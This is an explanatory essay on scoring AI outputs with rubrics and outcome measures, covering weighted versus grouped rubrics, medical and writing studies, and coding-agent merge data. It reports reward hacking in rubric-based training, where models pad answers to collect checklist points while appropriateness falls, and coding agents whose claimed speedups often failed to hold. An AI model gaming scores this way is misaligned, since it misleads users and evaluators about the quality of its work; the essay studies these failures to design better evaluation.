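Suppose an evaluator writes ten equally weighted criteria for a memo about the contract. Five cover what the contract says: the parties, the current price, the length of the term, the notice period, and any clause that could change the decision. The other five cover what to do: service history, alternatives, the market, a timetable, and a recommendation that follows from the contract. The last criterion in each group is decisive. A writer can easily meet the other eight by copying facts from the file.

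Memo 1 meets the eight easy criteria but misses both decisive ones. Memo 2 meets every criterion in the contract group and two easy criteria in the other group. Answer B meets only the two decisive criteria. The table compares the summed score with the score under a rule that gives half the marks for each complete group and none for an incomplete one.

| Output | Weighted sum | Complete groups only | Rubric cut to the two decisive criteria |
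|---|---|---|---|
| Memo 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Memo 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up the scores puts Memo 1 first, although it never mentions the price rise. Grouping the items corrects that, but it also makes every item compulsory, so Answer B gets no credit. An evaluator should therefore delete the items the manager doesn't need before grouping the rest.

Giving the decisive criteria extra weight is a weaker fix. If they count three times as much as the others, Memo 2 leads by 9/14 to 8/14, but two more easy criteria that only Memo 1 meets would put Memo 1 back ahead. *Bank-World* (2026), a test of AI agents on banking tasks, instead uses a gate, which multiplies the weighted sum by 1 if the output meets every mandatory criterion and by 0 otherwise. If both decisive criteria are mandatory, the two memos score 0 and Answer B wins with 0.2.

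The choice of scoring rule matters even more in training, which pushes a model towards whatever earns points most easily. When the criteria are simply summed, each adds 0.1, whether meeting it takes contract analysis or copying a line. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calculates that when a group must be complete to score, each criterion is worth the group's share of the score multiplied by the chance that the output meets all the others in the group.

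Suppose a model meets each of the four easy criteria 90 per cent of the time and the decisive one 20 per cent of the time, and that success on one criterion is independent of success on the others. Meeting the decisive criterion is then worth 0.5 × 0.9⁴ = 0.33 on average, and meeting an easy one is worth 0.5 × 0.9³ × 0.2 = 0.07.

### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the effects of training two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to answer medical questions with a weighted sum of checklist marks as the reward. Each training question had its own checklist, often of 20 to 30 items, and a model judge marked each item.

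The researchers then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria. They measured coverage by the score on the criteria specific to each question, and appropriateness by the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. One of these, for example, is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

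Training raised the smaller model's coverage score from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

One user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model's reply was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria that applied. The first required the reply to refer the parent to care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or so wordy that it might distract them from seeking care. The second required it either to ask for the missing context or to give advice for each likely situation.

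The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 cases and recording how the reward changed. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, which is no bigger than the change from a harmless paraphrase. An answer that dropped that advice and named an extra medical item would therefore score about six points higher than the original.

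Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the checklist into two to five groups. A group counts only if all its criteria hold, and it carries their combined weight:

group score = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × …

total = (sum of group weight × group score) / (sum of group weights)

Each group also ends with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. It voids only that group, unlike the condition that fails the whole output.

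With this reward, coverage rose to 35.0 and appropriateness was 36.8. The reply about the baby shrank to 5,277 characters and met both criteria. But appropriateness was still 17 points below the untrained model's score.

One of the paper's examples shows a remaining weakness. In a case of neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four groups weighted 59, 118, 36 and 20. The group worth 59 fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent evaluation. Because the group scores are added together, an answer that failed this group and passed the rest would score 174/233, or 0.75. An evaluator who thinks nothing can make up for missing an emergency needs a gate over the whole rubric. Another group fails if the answer lacks a closing summary of the safety message, which makes a presentation choice compulsory.

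### Whether the adding-up was to blame

The researchers trained several variants to find the cause. These are the main results for the smaller model:

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with the length limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with critical criteria tripled in weight | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Original criteria, grouped word for word | 33.8 | 34.9 |
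| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for a group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| Sum, with one criterion on appropriateness added | 33.7 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric, with the same criterion added | 35.3 | 43.1 |

Length alone doesn't explain the collapse in appropriateness, because halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. A strong penalty for drifting from the untrained model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage then rose only to 28.4, so the model had learned little. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness.

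Partial credit and a single overall mark did about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the results don't show that groups need it. In all these variants, the judge no longer marked each criterion alone. ProRubric's judge reads a whole group and returns one verdict, so it may also notice faults that no criterion names. The evidence therefore supports asking a judge about related criteria together more strongly than it supports multiplying separate marks.

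The choice of criteria matters too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that judges with a rubric preferred a trained model, while judges without one preferred the original. It attributed the disagreement to what the rubrics left out, because the trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up the scores instead, but its own results partly support Mahmoud and colleagues. Adding one criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person, improved the plain sum's results nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count this criterion as part of their method because it resembles what the physicians' criteria check. That is fair in an experiment, but an evaluator who knows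 what would serve the recipient should include it in the rubric.

Fine-tuning the model on example answers, each the best of six by rubric score, gave the highest appropriateness score, 66.3, and about the same coverage as ProRubric. The model did worse on medical and science exams, and the quality of the examples may explain much of the gain. Still, using a rubric to choose among finished answers seems to have done less damage here than using it as a reward.

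A model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the trained models' answers against the physicians' criteria. No physician read those answers. On a separate set of answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it did worse on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). When the judge came from the same family as the one used in training, the measured fall in appropriateness was 8.2 points instead of 28.1, so the size of the fall is much less certain than its direction.

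Sums didn't always do harm. In a further test with four general criteria, the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, which the paper doesn't fully explain. On ResearchQA, whose questions call for broad literature surveys, the sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. Coverage may also be the right aim for the procurement board.

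### Rubrics learned from expert work

An evaluator who can't say what makes expert work good may still be able to collect examples of it. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such examples to improve rubrics.

To test ordinary judging, they first took well-written research papers, removed one section from each, and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write replacements of similar length. When the same two models judged the sections without a rubric, they preferred the replacement to the original in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to generate, the replacement scored higher every time.

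Those rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section of this particular paper should convey. A model could score well by packing the whole paper into the introduction, while a human author who saved the details for later sections lost marks.

Li and colleagues then improved the instructions for writing rubrics in a loop:

1. A model follows the current instructions to write a rubric of four to six weighted criteria for each missing section.
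2. A judge scores the human original and a model's version against that rubric. The gap is the human score minus the model's.
3. Another model reads the instructions, the average scores and the judge's brief reasons, with the worst cases first. It rewrites the instructions to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
4. After several rounds, the researchers keep the best version.

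A length limit on the instructions forces each rewrite to merge criteria instead of adding more. The first trial used eight papers to rewrite the instructions and five others to check the result. On those five, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, and the average model score fell from 7.6 to 2.7. About three-quarters of the change in the gap between them came from the model's lower scores.

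The learned rubrics reward selection, economy and keeping to the purpose of the section. One set of instructions gives 35 to 40 per cent of the weight to staying in scope, and a single minor detail from elsewhere in the paper caps the score for that criterion at 5 out of 10. It also treats leaving things out as a sign of judgement. A similar rubric for the supplier memo would take marks off for including the service history.

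Some of the learned rules are doubtful. Under the same instructions, an abstract should contain no methods and no exact results beyond broad gains, yet medical journals commonly ask for both. Rules learned from so few papers may describe the habits of the papers' authors.

The researchers used the learned rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model. GPT-5.6 judged the results, on a scale where the human original scores 10:

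| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

For papers, they ran the loop three times, with the later rounds against the newly trained model. They counted only each model's lowest score on the three sets of rubrics. This was sensible, because after the first round of training the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on but 7.0 on the next set, where it had scored 10.4 before any training. They attribute the small gain on Wikipedia partly to a training judge that was too weak for the task.

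The story rubric also missed a large change in style. Training raised the average sentence length from 13 words to 27, while the human originals averaged 17. There is little reason to leave a property like this to a judge when a program can count it. A second reward came from a short program that compared features such as sentence length and punctuation with the original's. It brought the average down to 20 words without lowering the rubric score.

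The only human judges were the report's own authors, who made 38 comparisons. Without knowing which model wrote which text, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers and by 19 to 1 on stories. This is decent evidence that training improved the model. It doesn't show that the model now writes better than Claude, or nearly as well as the human authors, because nobody made those comparisons. Li and colleagues call these studies small and preliminary, and accept that the rubrics may favour a model trained on them. That could easily explain the trained model's lead of 0.2 on paper sections.

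### Must the human version win?

The loop works only if the expert's text is better than the model's. Li and colleagues expect a good judge to rank the expert's text higher, and they treat a judge that prefers the model's as faulty. They argue that rewards based on ordinary raters can't capture quality beyond those raters' taste. Prize-winning authors and highly rated Wikipedia articles, by contrast, have reputations that don't depend on the models under test.

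This is a reasonable defence for stories and Wikipedia. The credential is weaker for papers, because the researchers took the 13 that a model, Muse Spark 1.1, rated highest for writing quality out of 400. In the first trial, the same model also wrote the competing sections and judged them.

The more basic problem is that the method assumes the human's work is better. If a model wrote a better introduction than the paper's author, the loop would treat this as an error in the rubric and rewrite the instructions until the model's introduction lost. The loop stops only when it can no longer find a gap between the model and the human, so it can at best conclude that they are equally good. Eight of the ten models beat the human score on the second set of rubrics for papers, but the final ranking uses each model's lowest score, and another round would look for new ways to put the human ahead.

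A model's version may sometimes be better. In the study of literary imitations, even expert writers tended to prefer the fine-tuned model's passages. The judges that preferred machine-written paper sections may have had poor taste, as Li and colleagues assume, or some of those sections may have been better. We can't tell which from the experiment, because no competent reader compared the sections without knowing who wrote them.

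The strongest evidence that the rubric measures writing quality comes from human papers of different quality. Well-written papers beat GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, middling ones by 0.95 and poor ones by 0.37. If the rubric rewarded only human authorship, the three gaps should have been similar. However, even the poorly written papers scored higher than GPT-5.6, so the rubric may also reward sounding human.

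An evaluator can keep the loop but change its assumption, so that the target is whichever version competent readers preferred without labels, even when that was the model's. Some pairs should contain two human texts or two model texts, so that recognising the author doesn't help. At the $7.50 per comparison paid in the study of literary imitations, three expert readers for each of the 52 sections in the first trial would have cost $1,170. Sections of a paper take longer to judge than short passages, so the real cost might be several times that, but that is still small compared with the cost of training a model on the wrong target.

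### Other defences against rubric gaming

*Rubric gaming* means raising the score without improving the output. Padding is the most obvious form. To discourage it, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, combine coverage with *precision*, the share of an answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct. When both count equally, the score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

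Suppose Answer A meets all ten of the original criteria in 100 sentences, but only ten of those sentences are necessary. Its coverage is 1 and its precision is 0.1, so it scores 0.18. Answer B has a coverage of 0.2 and a precision of 1, so it scores 0.33.

On one medical test set, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, a model trained only for coverage beat its untrained version in 10.6 per cent of comparisons. When training also rewarded precision, the model won 68.0 per cent, and its answers were much shorter with similar coverage. But a sentence counts as necessary if it helps to meet a criterion, so sentences about the service history still won't be penalised if the rubric asks for it.

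Judges also give credit for things an answer doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted the content it required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 per cent of the cases it had originally passed, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. To correct this, they mark whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether the required content is present and whether evidence supports it, then use the lowest of the three marks. An evaluator can run the same test by removing clause 14 from a good memo and checking that the memo then fails.

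Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of such false credits came from criteria that required two things when the answer supplied only one. Grouped verdicts may carry the same risk, since "all five must hold" is itself a compound criterion. The evaluator could have the judge mark each item separately and let a program combine the marks, but then small errors compound. A judge that correctly passes each item 95 per cent of the time will correctly pass all five only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵), which is a good reason to keep groups small.

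A fixed rubric also lets a model use the same trick on every question, such as opening with a tidy list to look well organised. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no trick works every time. Late in training, this raised the scores a stronger judge gave by up to 3 points on a medical benchmark and 7 on a science one. Scores still fell from their peak, but by less. On the science benchmark, the largest model's score fell 16.4 points with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 points with all of them included.

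*CARE* (2026) adds criteria aimed at particular tricks and sets the whole score to zero if an answer fails any of them. Strict rules like this can hinder training. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that pass-or-fail marking produces many ties, and a model learns nothing from a batch of answers that all get the same score. When the ProRubric researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the batches were tied. Ties matter less to someone choosing between finished outputs, who can reject those that fail and have people compare the rest.

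### A rubric for the supplier contract

For the manager with five minutes, an evaluator could use one gate and two criteria with failure clauses:

| Part | What the output must do | Fails even so if |
|---|---|---|
| Gate on the whole score | State correctly what the contract allows either side to do | – |
| Warning, worth half | Give every term that could change her decision, with the clause number | The term comes after the first few lines |
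| Advice, worth half | Recommend renewing, refusing or renegotiating, for a reason found in the contract | She would need to read more before she could act |

Answer B scores 1 if it is right about clause 14, and 0 if that clause applies to another product line. Answer A fails the warning criterion because it puts the clause on page four, so it scores at most a half, however many other topics it covers. If two outputs tie, the judge can mark every sentence the manager could skip, and the output with fewer marked sentences wins.

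Because this rubric is written in advance, it could miss an answer whose main value is something nobody expected. The evaluator can look for these answers by asking a few competent readers which answer they prefer before showing them the rubric. If they prefer an answer that scores poorly on the rubric, either the answer's polish misled them or the rubric lacks a criterion, and someone has to read the answer carefully to find out which.

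## Checking verdicts against what recipients did with the output

Any verdict on the two contract answers, whether from a panel, a model or a rubric, is a prediction about how well each answer would serve the manager. An *outcome measure* is a record of what happened after an output reached its recipient, such as whether the manager used it, corrected it or threw it away. An evaluator can use this record to check whether the verdicts were right.

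### Choosing an outcome measure

The evaluator should ask of each measure whether it could have come out badly if the output had been poor. Suppose Answer B misreads clause 14, and the evaluator has to choose among these records:

| What happened next | Could it have come out badly? |
|---|---|
| The manager opened the answer | No, because she has to open it before she can find a fault |
| She thanked the analyst | Hardly, since people can like an answer that serves them badly |
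| She followed the advice | Only if she noticed the error, and she has no legal training |
| A lawyer corrected the answer before she signed | Yes, if the lawyer read the contract |
| She had to reopen the decision within a year | Yes, but late, and sometimes for unrelated reasons |

Most measures fall somewhere between yes and no. Suppose a measure comes out well for a share g of good outputs and a share h of poor ones. If a share q of all outputs are good, it comes out well at a rate of

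qg + (1 − q)h.

Let q be the share of outputs that are good, and let g and h be the shares of good and poor outputs that a measure records as successes. When a better system raises q, the measured success rate rises by the increase in q multiplied by g − h. Suppose a new system raises the share of good answers by 20 percentage points. If managers follow 90 per cent of good answers and 80 per cent of poor ones, the share they follow rises by only 2 points. If a lawyer passes 90 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of poor ones, the pass rate rises by 12 points. An evaluator can estimate h by collecting outputs later shown to be wrong and calculating what share of them the measure recorded as successes.

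To check a panel, the evaluator records its verdicts, delivers the outputs regardless of what the panel thought of them, and waits. Where a mistake would be expensive, a lawyer can check every answer first, and the evaluator can count the corrections. These are invented results for 200 contract answers:

| Panel's verdict | Answers | Lawyer had to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 120 | 12 (10%) |
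| Poor | 80 | 20 (25%) |

The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the panel's verdicts probably predict something. The evaluator should then sort the same 200 answers by length. If short and long answers also differ by 15 points, the verdicts may add no information beyond length.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed its tests

The best evidence on outcomes comes from software, where people propose and accept changes in public. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, gives a model 500 real problems from open-source projects and runs tests on the code it writes. In ordinary work, that code would be submitted as a *pull request*, a proposed change that goes to one of the maintainers who look after the project. The maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for something better.

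METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared passing automated tests with satisfying a project's maintainers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and METR asked them to review it much as they normally would.

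METR also included 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate therefore scores 50 per cent.

On this adjusted scale, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test scores. METR's averages imply that the models passed the tests on about 58 per cent of problems and that maintainers would have accepted about 23 per cent, or 33 per cent after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing changes, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

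The adjustment is rough. It corrects for good changes that maintainers refused but not for poor ones they accepted, so the true figure could be below 33 per cent. The 68 per cent also has a margin of error of about 13 points, which METR leaves out of its intervals. If the real rate were 55 per cent rather than 68, the models' average would be about 41 per cent, still well short of 58 per cent.

Maintainers could give three reasons for refusing a change: it didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or the code was poor, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many refusals were for functional errors rather than style. A buyer who looked only at test scores would have seen a clear improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, but the acceptance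 rate hardly changed. Maintainers refused much of the additional code that passed the tests because its quality was poor.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers write such tests to check a particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid change.

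The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after comments. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Newer models may also do better. The study measures expert judgement under realistic instructions, which only approximates an outcome because nobody merged any of the code.

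### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Real merges avoid that artificial setting. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off every customer's access to the model for 19 days. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the ban as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes people's circumstances without their choosing it. Most affected developers switched to Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark.

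Hua followed the public pull requests of 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other, which removes anything that affected both. Suppose the Fable 5 users' merge rate fell from 93 to 91 per cent when they lost the model, while the other group's fell from 92 to 91. The estimated effect of losing Fable 5 would be a drop of one percentage point.

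With access to Fable 5, developers merged 1.4 percentage points more of their pull requests within seven days (95 per cent interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also studied 1,208 developers who switched models at one of five ordinary upgrades. Their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

The ban makes this a good way to isolate the effect of having the model, since developers who choose a new model for themselves may differ from those who don't. But the merge rate was very unlikely to be low. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95 per cent themselves, and 90 per cent had no approval from anyone else. The typical merge came less than half an hour after the request. In the week before an upgrade, developers about to switch already merged 94.5 per cent of their requests within seven days, and 83.8 per cent of these developers merged every one.

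A merge in this sample therefore shows mainly that the developer was satisfied. Suppose developers merge 97 per cent of their good changes and 92 per cent of their poor ones. Even if Fable 5 had raised the share of good changes by 20 percentage points, the merge rate would have risen by only one point, well within Hua's interval. The study can't show whether the model made a large difference to quality or none.

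Hua anticipates part of this objection and reports outcomes that had more room to change. The share of requests merged within an hour started at about 75 per cent and didn't change with access to Fable 5 (0.0 points, −5.8 to +5.8), but whoever wrote the request still decides whether to merge it. Developers who upgraded got 2.4 per cent more requests merged per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9 to +10.2 per cent, so a gain of 10 per cent remains possible.

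The most useful of these outcomes is the share of pull requests that failed an automated check, because a test can fail even when the author is satisfied. That share changed by 0.3 points after the upgrades (−1.4 to +2.0), which is decent evidence that newer models didn't break more or fewer tests in everyday work. However, Hua couldn't estimate the change for the ban, and METR's maintainers found many problems in code that passed its tests.

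Hua suspects that developers mostly give models tasks that the older ones could already do. If so, the benchmark gain was real but made little difference to those tasks, and a buyer with similar work could save money by staying with the older model. Alternatively, Fable 5 may have written better code and nobody checked. Independent programmers could test which explanation is right by reviewing a few hundred of the changes without knowing which model wrote them. They would need the code, but Hua's published dataset replaces the links to it with anonymous IDs to protect the developers' identities.

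### What a merge or a refusal leaves out

Some code has a purpose that anyone can measure directly. Coding agents, which are models that carry out programming tasks on their own, often propose changes that are meant to make a program faster. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, took 30 such changes that projects had merged and ran the code before and after each one:

| Result | Merged changes |
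|---|---|
| Met the researchers' criterion for delivering the improvement | 18 |
| Made the program faster, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| Brought no significant gain or made the program slower | 9 |

The last row covers only 30 changes, so the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 49 per cent. Fourteen of the 30 also altered how the program behaved on inputs its tests didn't cover, which may matter more to users than the speed.

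In one example, an agent proposed a change to the scheduling program Cal.com and reported that it cut a slow step from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter limit in the accompanying test, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived. The maintainers did review this change, unlike most of the authors in Hua's sample, but the discussion contains no repeat timing or other check of the claimed speedup that justified it.

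Qi and colleagues also managed to run 23 changes that projects had rejected, and the claimed improvement held up in 6 of them (26 per cent), compared with 60 per cent of the merged changes. Maintainers may have noticed some difference between the two groups. The comparison is rough because the researchers selected the groups differently and tested the rejected changes in a smaller pilot.

Reputation seems to have mattered a good deal. Acceptance rose from 31–37 per cent to 70 per cent as an agent built up a record in a project, whereas changes with tests were no more likely to be accepted than changes without them. Relying on reputation is a sensible way for a busy maintainer to save time, but an evaluator who compares two agents by their merge rates will partly be measuring which one has been around longer.

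A rejection can be just as hard to interpret. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) studied 8,106 bug fixes proposed by five agents, of which projects merged 65 per cent. They read 326 of the pull requests that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason, in 22.1 per cent of cases, was that another pull request had already solved the problem. Failed tests accounted for 18.1 per cent and wrong or incomplete fixes for 15.3 per cent. Together with build and deployment failures, these technical faults accounted for 126 of the 326, or 39 per cent.

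This can distort comparisons between agents. Projects merged 82 per cent of the fixes from OpenAI's Codex and 43 per cent of those from another agent, Devin. But 27 of the 50 closed Devin requests in the sample had expired automatically after a period of inactivity, and some of those fixes may have been good. An evaluator should therefore record the reason for each refusal, and either leave duplicates out of the count or report them separately.

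### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each project has a client's brief, the client's files and a finished version by a paid professional. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's version with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. Because the evaluators stand in for the client, their verdict is also a judgement about an outcome, but they examine the complete deliverable rather than just a description.

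When the index was new, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for three models from the middle of 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports figures for the newest models, taken from comparisons that Anthropic published in November.

| Model | Share of projects a client would accept |
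|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | about 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The failed outputs often look good at first. One client wanted a floor plan and a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was badly misshapen and had no surface textures. These flaws could be discovered only by opening the 3D file, where they were obvious.

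The Center for AI Safety also built a model judge that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It tuned the judge on four earlier models so that its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3 per cent, then tried it on two newer models. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for people, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent for people. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

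These figures also show that the judge accepted a larger share of the projects people refused when they came from GPT-5.5 than when they came from earlier models. Even if it accepted every GPT-5.5 project that people accepted, it must have accepted at least (17.9 − 6.25)/93.75, or 12 per cent, of those they refused. For the earlier models, that share can't have been much above 3 per cent, because the judge accepted only about 3 per cent of all their projects. The newer models' failures were apparently much harder for it to tell from successes. Testing a judge on last year's outputs is therefore not enough, because it may reject crude failures but still accept polished ones.

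Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index and two similar tests to correlate with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean a model could do a whole job.

Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tried models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, where a model has to find the context for itself. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent on the criteria. As with the contract memos, that doesn't mean two-thirds of the work was usable. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch AI sets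 for an employee.

### Waiting for the result

A judgement can also come too early. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested this with research ideas about language models. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated AI-written ideas above those of human experts. In the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, written by either an expert or a model. Each spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Other researchers then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

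Ratings fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost the lead they had held as proposals, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures. A proposal can sound original because nobody has yet discovered that the method doesn't work or that its gains are tiny. The sample is small and the ideas came from an older model, so the study is better evidence of how far proposals can mislead reviewers than of how good current models are at research.

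The final ratings are still opinions, but the reviewers had seen experimental results. An evaluator who can't pay for 100 hours of work on every idea could have a random sample of the ideas carried out and see how well the first ratings predicted the results.

In education, the verdict on an AI tool can reverse depending on when its effects are measured. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some with only their books and notes. Compared with the pupils who had only books and notes, practice grades were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127 per cent higher with the version that gave hints.

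All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had never had one, while those who had received hints did about as well as pupils without AI. The ordinary chatbot helped pupils finish the exercises, but the purpose of practice is to learn, and a pupil could get a good practice grade by copying correct answers. An evaluator who had written down what the pupils needed to be able to do afterwards would have judged the chatbot by the exam.

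### When taste can be scored by its results

Researchers use taste to decide which experiment to run next, because no rule identifies the most informative one. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) scored such choices on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, which limits how much the model's own programming skill affects the score.

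The score depends on how much computing the experiments needed. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient by this measure as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. If that attempt needed 100 hours of computing, Opus 5.5 would get equally far with about 43 hours. The models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Persuasive writing can do little to raise the score, because a badly chosen experiment uses up computing however well someone argues for it.

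The same method wouldn't work for a short story. Efficiency is how much work it takes to reach a given result, and on a research task people can agree on what the result is before anyone starts. Two good stories written from the same prompt don't reach the same result, and a story isn't better because its author needed fewer drafts. Somebody has to read it to find out whether it is good, so the evaluator is relying on a panel again.

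Sales figures and the share of readers who finish a book are one kind of outcome, but they also depend on the cover, the publicity and the author's fame. Waiting for later generations to judge a work can take too long, as with Caravaggio, who was out of favour for two centuries.

Prose with a practical purpose can be tested by what readers do after reading it. An evaluator could give Answer A to 50 managers and Answer B to another 50, allow them five minutes, and count how many in each group decide to have clause 14 struck out. A misleading or badly arranged answer would lower the count. This tests whether the writing serves its purpose, which is all the manager needs, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between two poems.

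### Whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest

Most people who choose a model have no outcomes of their own yet, so they rely on benchmark scores. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, collected 28 cases in which systems did well on standard measures but disappointed in use. They attribute the gap to three recurring problems:

- *Proxy displacement* is treating something easy to measure as if it were the thing that matters. A fluent legal citation, for example, may refer to no valid authority.
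- *Temporal collapse* is mistaking success with AI help today for lasting ability, as with pupils who finish their exercises but can't do the next ones alone.
- *Distributional concealment* is reporting an average that hides poor results for some people. One health system used cost to represent medical need and enrolled too few Black patients.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose to measure *utility*, the change in what a person can do because they used the system:

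utility = ability after − ability before

The right baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. To measure immediate help, the evaluator compares what a person can do with AI against what they could do without it at the time. To measure lasting benefit, the evaluator compares what the person can do alone afterwards with what they could do alone at the start. A chatbot may do well on the first comparison and badly on the second, so combining them into one score would hide the poor result.

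The 28 cases show that the gap can appear in many fields, but not how often it does, because Mondal and Bhardwaj were looking for cases where it appeared. Some involve older kinds of software, such as a hospital alarm that missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases. To estimate how far a benchmark score can be trusted, someone would have to choose deployments without knowing how they turned out.

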